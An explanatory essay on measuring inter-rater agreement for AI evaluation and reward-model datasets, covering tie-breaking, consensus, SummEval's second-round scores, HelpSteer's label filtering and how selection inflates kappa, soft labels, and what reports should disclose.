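Suppose each answer has two possible labels, only one of them right, and each rater independently picks the right one 80 per cent of the time. Two raters will both be right on 64 per cent of answers, both be wrong on 4 per cent, and disagree on the other 32 per cent.

| Procedure | Final label | Final labels that are right | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The label that most of three raters chose | 90% | All |
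| Third rater as tie-breaker | The third rater's label, where the first two differ | 90% | All |
| Expert's ruling | The expert's label, where the first two differ | 94%, if the expert is right 95% of the time | All |
| Discussion to consensus | The label of whoever prevails | 64% to 96% | All |
| Second round with earlier scores visible | The majority or average of the revised labels | Depends on who gives way | All |
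| Deletion | The label that both raters gave | 94% | 68% |

A tie-breaker produces the same labels as a majority of three, but has to look at only a third of the answers. With more than two options, all three raters may differ. This happened in 152 of 3,600 cases in one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, and a senior researcher decided them. In the two earlier stages, pairs of raters discussed their disagreements and went to the senior researcher only if they couldn't agree.

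Discussion would reach 96 per cent accuracy only if the rater with the right label won every argument. If the more senior rater always wins, accuracy is 80 per cent, no better than one person working alone. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a study of group judgments, notes that successful deliberation can depend on training people to argue well and grouping compatible people.

In this example, deleting the disputed labels is as accurate as using the expert and costs less, but it loses almost a third of the answers. In practice, those will include many of the hardest ones.

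Calculating the percentages also requires assuming that a right label exists. If Ana prefers the short headache answer and Ben the long one, a tie-breaker just adds a third person's taste. The final label then shows which taste got more votes, but not whether the vote was 2–1 or unanimous.

### Agreement before and after raters confer

Agreement is evidence of reliability only if raters work independently, because raters who confer can influence each other's labels. Suppose two raters toss coins to choose between two labels. They will agree half the time, for a kappa of 0. If they then compare labels, kappa depends on how often one of them gives way. If one gives way in half of their disagreements, agreement rises to 75 per cent and kappa to 0.50. If one always gives way, kappa rises to 1.

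Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that when raters settle uncertainties by consensus, their agreement is "deceptively higher" and no longer indicates whether other people could reproduce the labels. Another team would have the written instructions but not the discussions that led to the consensus.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* reports that people estimating a quantity typically move towards the more common values when they learn what others have guessed, so a group can seem to agree on a figure that is far from the truth. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that some studies found that such exchanges improve estimates, while others found that they cause herding. Conferring may therefore improve raters' labels, but their agreement afterwards can't show that it did.

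The solution is to save each rater's first labels and calculate agreement from those. *Reflective Computing* (2026), in which two raters scored computing systems, did this. After the first round, 309 disagreements about 126 systems went to adjudication, which was based on the evidence for both scores. One of the raters later scored many of the systems again from fuller sources, but had already seen the disputed scores, so the paper doesn't count this as a second test of agreement.

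*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI retrieval systems, kept a log of what both raters had chosen before a third rater settled their disagreement. It also warns that the perfect kappas for 15 free-text fields reflect text entered by consensus. But where the log had no entry, the researchers assumed that both raters had originally given the final label, so any dispute that raters settled without logging it would count as agreement.

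First-round agreement describes individual raters' labels, but the settled labels may be more reliable. In the example above, two raters agree 68 per cent of the time, but the majority votes of two separate panels of three would agree 81 per cent. Measuring the reliability of settled labels requires a second panel to repeat the whole procedure without contact with the first.

Researchers can also use disputes to improve the instructions. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) asked experts whether one Chinese government directive continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed an earlier one, or was unrelated to it. Experts drew the line between related and unrelated directives in different places, so Chang and colleagues wrote a training guide with 90 worked examples. Two newly trained raters then independently labelled 30 new pairs, many of them borderline, and reached a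 kappa of 0.52. Thirty pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the raters' agreement did not come from discussing the pairs.

In a separate check for the project, two experts agreed 88 per cent of the time on whether directives were related, but each agreed only about 44 per cent of the time with the original reference labels, which followed an earlier, looser rule. Chang and colleagues have since relabelled 173 pairs under the new rule.

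### SummEval's second round

A well-known case of raters seeing each other's scores comes from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of 1,600 model-written news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.413 among the experts and 0.492 among the crowdworkers. (The paper also calls these figures kappas.)

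The three experts then did a second round, in which they could see each other's first scores. If one expert's score was more than two points from another's, and the other two experts were within a point of each other, the outlying expert had to recheck their score. If scores were more than two points apart but there was no such outlier, all three experts rechecked theirs. Alpha rose to 0.713.

Suppose three experts rate a summary's consistency as 5, 5 and 2. Only the expert who gave the 2 has to look again. If that expert changes the score to 4, the average squared difference between pairs of scores falls from 6 to 0.67. Because alpha squares the differences, a few revisions like this can raise it a great deal. Disagreement relative to chance fell by about half between the rounds.

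Some of the low scores were probably slips that the second round would have corrected. But the expert who gave the 2 might have spotted an invented fact that the others missed, and the rule would still have asked only that expert to reconsider. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that showing experts the scores could pull their revised scores towards the average, and say they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

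The 0.713 therefore doesn't show that three new experts would agree that well. The 0.413 is a better guide, since the experts had not yet seen each other's scores. The second-round scores may still be more accurate. Researchers could test this by having new experts score some of the summaries independently and checking which round's scores they match more closely. The crowdworkers' scores can't be used for this test, because their averages had almost no correlation with the experts'.

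Later studies of product-review summaries report similar increases. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), average alpha rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in a second round, with the largest gain for specificity, from 0.34 to 0.76. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86, which the paper says validates its evaluation framework. That conclusion holds only if the raters hadn't seen or discussed each other's scores before the second round.

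### How agreement rose in the HelpSteer datasets

Deleting disputed labels can raise agreement even if no rater changes a rating. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA and its labelling contractor, Scale AI, built a dataset for training reward models. About 1,000 raters scored answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

At least three raters scored each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The dataset includes only the three sets of scores that agreed most. During the project, the team clarified the guidelines on edge cases, such as whether coherence should account for earlier turns of the conversation. The contractor also reviewed the labels and removed some from raters whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped answers whose helpfulness scores differed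 by more than two points, which removed about 10 per cent of the samples. Together, the researchers and the contractor excluded about half of the labels.

| Attribute | Kappa at first | After improvements | After the final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
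| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

The kappas are quadratically weighted. The "improvements" combine clearer guidelines, which may have made raters agree more, with the removal of raters and outlying scores, which would raise kappa anyway. The table doesn't show their effects separately.

The final step only removed answers, and it filtered them on helpfulness alone. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which correlates closely with helpfulness. It rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which hardly correlate with helpfulness. If the filter had mainly caught careless raters, we would expect better agreement on all five attributes. It seems instead to have removed answers that people found hard to score for helpfulness.

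The kappa of 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues found after restoring the excluded labels isn't directly comparable with 0.791, because it measures agreement on preferences derived from the scores. Subtracting one score from another combines the noise in both, though it also cancels out a rater's general strictness. The first-stage figure of 0.465 is a closer comparison because, like 0.791, it measures agreement on the scores themselves, but it predates the clearer guidelines.

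*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a companion dataset, isolates the effect of selection. Three to five raters compared the two answers to each prompt on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie.

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All preferences | 0.489 |
| The three closest for each pair, if they span no more than two points | 0.843 |
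| The same, without pairs whose average rounds to zero | 0.878 |

For example, if four raters chose −3, −1, 2 and 3, the researchers set aside the −3, then dropped the pair because the remaining three labels still spanned four points. They conclude that the final kappa suggests good reliability. But nobody relabelled anything between the first row and the last, so the best estimate of how well two raters agree is still 0.489.

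Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed similar steps for the next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and report a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs labelled by more than 6,400 people, ranging from 0.857 for multilingual pairs to 0.897 for programming. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, as well as the removal of outlying labels and disputed pairs. Qualified specialists may well agree more, but a kappa calculated after all these steps can't show how much each contributed. They compare their figure with the earlier dataset's 0.878, but the 0.890 includes pairs whose average rounds to zero, so the earlier dataset's 0.843 is the fairer comparison.

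### High agreement from random labels

Suppose five raters toss coins to decide which of two answers is better. At least three of them must choose the same answer, so researchers who keep only the three labels most in agreement will find perfect agreement on every pair of answers. The remaining labels will favour the first answer in about half of the pairs and the second in the rest, so chance agreement is about 50 per cent and kappa is 1, even though the labels contain no information about the answers.

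The effect is smaller on a longer scale, but still large. The table shows what happens if raters choose every score completely at random.

| Random labels | What researchers keep | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters, two options | The three labels most in agreement | 0 | 1.00 |
| Five raters, scores from 0 to 4 | The three scores most in agreement | 0 | 0.82 |
| Three raters, scores from 0 to 4 | Answers whose scores span no more than two points | 0 | 0.50 |

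The last two rows use quadratic weights. In the last row, 52 per cent of answers remain. Among those, the average squared difference between two raters' scores is 1.54, compared with 3.08 for two scores drawn from the whole pool, so kappa is 1 − 1.54 ÷ 3.08 = 0.50.

The HelpSteer labels weren't random, as their kappas before selection show. Most answers in HelpSteer2 had only three raters, so the second row greatly overstates the kappa that random scores would have produced there. But a kappa of 0.8 or 0.9 after selection isn't by itself evidence that the raters could tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers can check how much their selection rules inflate agreement by shuffling the original labels among the items, applying the same rules, and reporting the resulting kappa.

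### Does filtering produce better labels?

A dataset can have an inflated kappa and still be good for training. Deleting disputed answers removes many mistakes, and a reward model may learn more from a small set of accurate labels than from a large set of unreliable ones.

Wang and colleagues' reward models seem to support this. A version of Llama 3 trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8 per cent on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer. The same base model scored 73.9 per cent with Anthropic's much larger helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 66.1 per cent with the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer. But HelpSteer2 also had answers from stronger models and a different mix of prompts, so filtering may explain only part of the difference.

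Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the same pairs, once with the raters' combined label and once with every rater's label. They then tested how often each model predicted individual raters' choices.

| Dataset and type of reward model | Trained on combined labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry | 68.3% | 67.8% |
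| HelpSteer2, score prediction | 66.9% | 67.5% |

With 500 test pairs from each dataset, differences this small could be due to chance. The experiment gives little reason to think that combining labels makes a reward model much better or worse at predicting preferences. It doesn't test the effect of deleting disputed pairs.

A filter can also introduce mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used reward models to check preference labels, keeping those that matched the models' scores and reversing the others. When the paper tested this with an older reward model, human judges agreed with only 69 per cent of the kept labels and 57 per cent of the reversed ones, where guessing would give 50. The paper's own filter did better. Reversing a label is riskier than deleting it, because a mistaken reversal trains a model on the opposite of what the rater meant.

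The main drawback for training is the loss of minority views. Suppose 20 per cent of raters sincerely consider a type of answer offensive. They supply 20 per cent of the original labels, but a majority of three raters will call such an answer offensive only 10 per cent of the time. If researchers keep the three most similar labels out of five, the figure drops to 6 per cent. It could fall to zero if they also remove raters who often disagree with others. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that people whose experience is most relevant to a task may be rare on crowdwork platforms, so a majority vote will usually override them.

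Deleting disputed answers from a test set makes the test easier. The automated judge that labelled answers alongside Ana, Ben and Cleo matched the majority on 84 of 100 answers. If researchers had deleted the 30 disputed answers, it would have scored 87 per cent (61 out of 70).

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of an AI agent that helps people reflect, tested its automated judges only on items where two people agreed. This avoids marking a judge wrong for matching one of two reasonable raters. But the judges then labelled all 17,930 conversation turns, including unclear ones, where their accuracy is probably lower. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, removed 15 per cent of its samples because raters couldn't agree on the better output, and reports an alpha of 0.701. If that figure covers only the remaining samples, alpha for the full set would have been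 lower.

There is sometimes good reason to delete disputed items from a test. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an automated judge, where people were likely to disagree about the answers. In 21 of the 50 most divisive prompts, some models complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In another six, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that model lost in five of them. Including these prompts penalises developers for a cautious policy that many users would support. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing them from tests of general ability, though a benchmark could also keep them in a separate set and report how each model behaves.

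### Keeping every label

Researchers can avoid choosing a winner by training on the distribution of labels. If three of five raters prefer the short headache answer, for example, a soft label records the preference as 0.6. If *p* is the model's predicted probability that a rater will prefer the short answer, the usual training loss is

loss = −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*)

If three of five raters prefer one response, a soft label of 0.6 records that split. The training loss is then lowest when the model's predicted probability *p* that this response is preferred is 0.6, whereas with a majority label the loss keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. Training on all five labels separately has the same effect on average as the soft label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from several datasets, including MultiPref and two versions of HelpSteer. Soft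 labels can record only the disagreement that remains in the data after earlier filtering.

A probability of 0.6 could mean that most people slightly prefer the short answer, or that two groups have strong and opposite views. Some methods therefore keep more detail. *Dealing with Disagreements* trains a model to predict each rater's labels separately, which preserves consistent minority views but requires many labels from each rater. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. If two raters agree that one answer is good but disagree on whether the other is "normal" or "bad", the method treats both opinions as valid. It removes only labels that contradict the stated preference, so it captures disagreement about how much better an answer is but not about which answer is better.

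Keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. As a compromise, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each label's loss by a weight that is lower for unreliable labels. Giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves reduces noise without reducing the influence of consistent dissenters. Ghafouri and colleagues also propose giving less weight to items on which raters disagree with each other, but that would weaken minority views much as deletion would.

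Researchers can also score models on the distribution. On the headache pair, a model that predicts 0.6 has a squared error of 0, while a model that predicts everyone will prefer the short answer has an error of 0.16. But five raters give only a rough estimate of what people in general think. If 60 per cent of all raters prefer the short answer, a panel of five will split three to two for it only 35 per cent of the time. Average scores over many items are more dependable than the score on any one item.

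Kraus and Kroll recommend first deciding whether disagreement is noise or signal. An expert can rule on what a written policy requires, but not on which answer someone prefers.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can interpret an agreement figure only if they know what happened to the labels before researchers calculated it. A report should state:

- how many raters labelled each item, and whether they could see or discuss each other's labels
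- raw agreement, a chance-corrected coefficient and the distribution of labels, all from the first independent round
- how the researchers settled disputes, and how many items this affected
- how many raters, labels and items they removed, at what stage and by what rule
- any agreement figure calculated after removal, next to the figure from before it
- any training or unwritten rulings that another team would need to repeat the work

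*HelpSteer2* has better reporting than many papers, since it gives kappa at three stages and the amount of data the team excluded. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, calculated alpha separately for each type of behaviour, before its raters reached consensus. It could estimate alpha for only 36 of the 49 types, which a single overall figure would have hidden.

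Reporting results separately for each kind of item is useful for the same reason. Artstein describes a project in which four raters scored how coherent a virtual character's replies were. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for direct answers, but only 0.097 for replies in which the character evaded the question. Chang and colleagues report models' scores separately for pairs on which their experts agreed and pairs on which they disagreed, so readers can see how the models did on the disputed cases.

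Releasing the individual labels is better still, because others can then try different rules. Zhang and colleagues could analyse the disputed pairs in HelpSteer2 only because its creators supplied the labels they had left out. A short note should accompany the data, such as this one for an invented dataset:

Three raters independently labelled 1,000 answers as harmful or harmless, and 30 per cent of their labels were "harmful". Raw agreement was 80 per cent and alpha was 0.52. The raters disagreed on 300 answers. A senior rater settled 260 of these under the written policy and removed the other 40 because the policy did not cover them. The raters' original labels for the remaining 960 answers had an alpha of 0.56. The release includes all 3,000 original labels.
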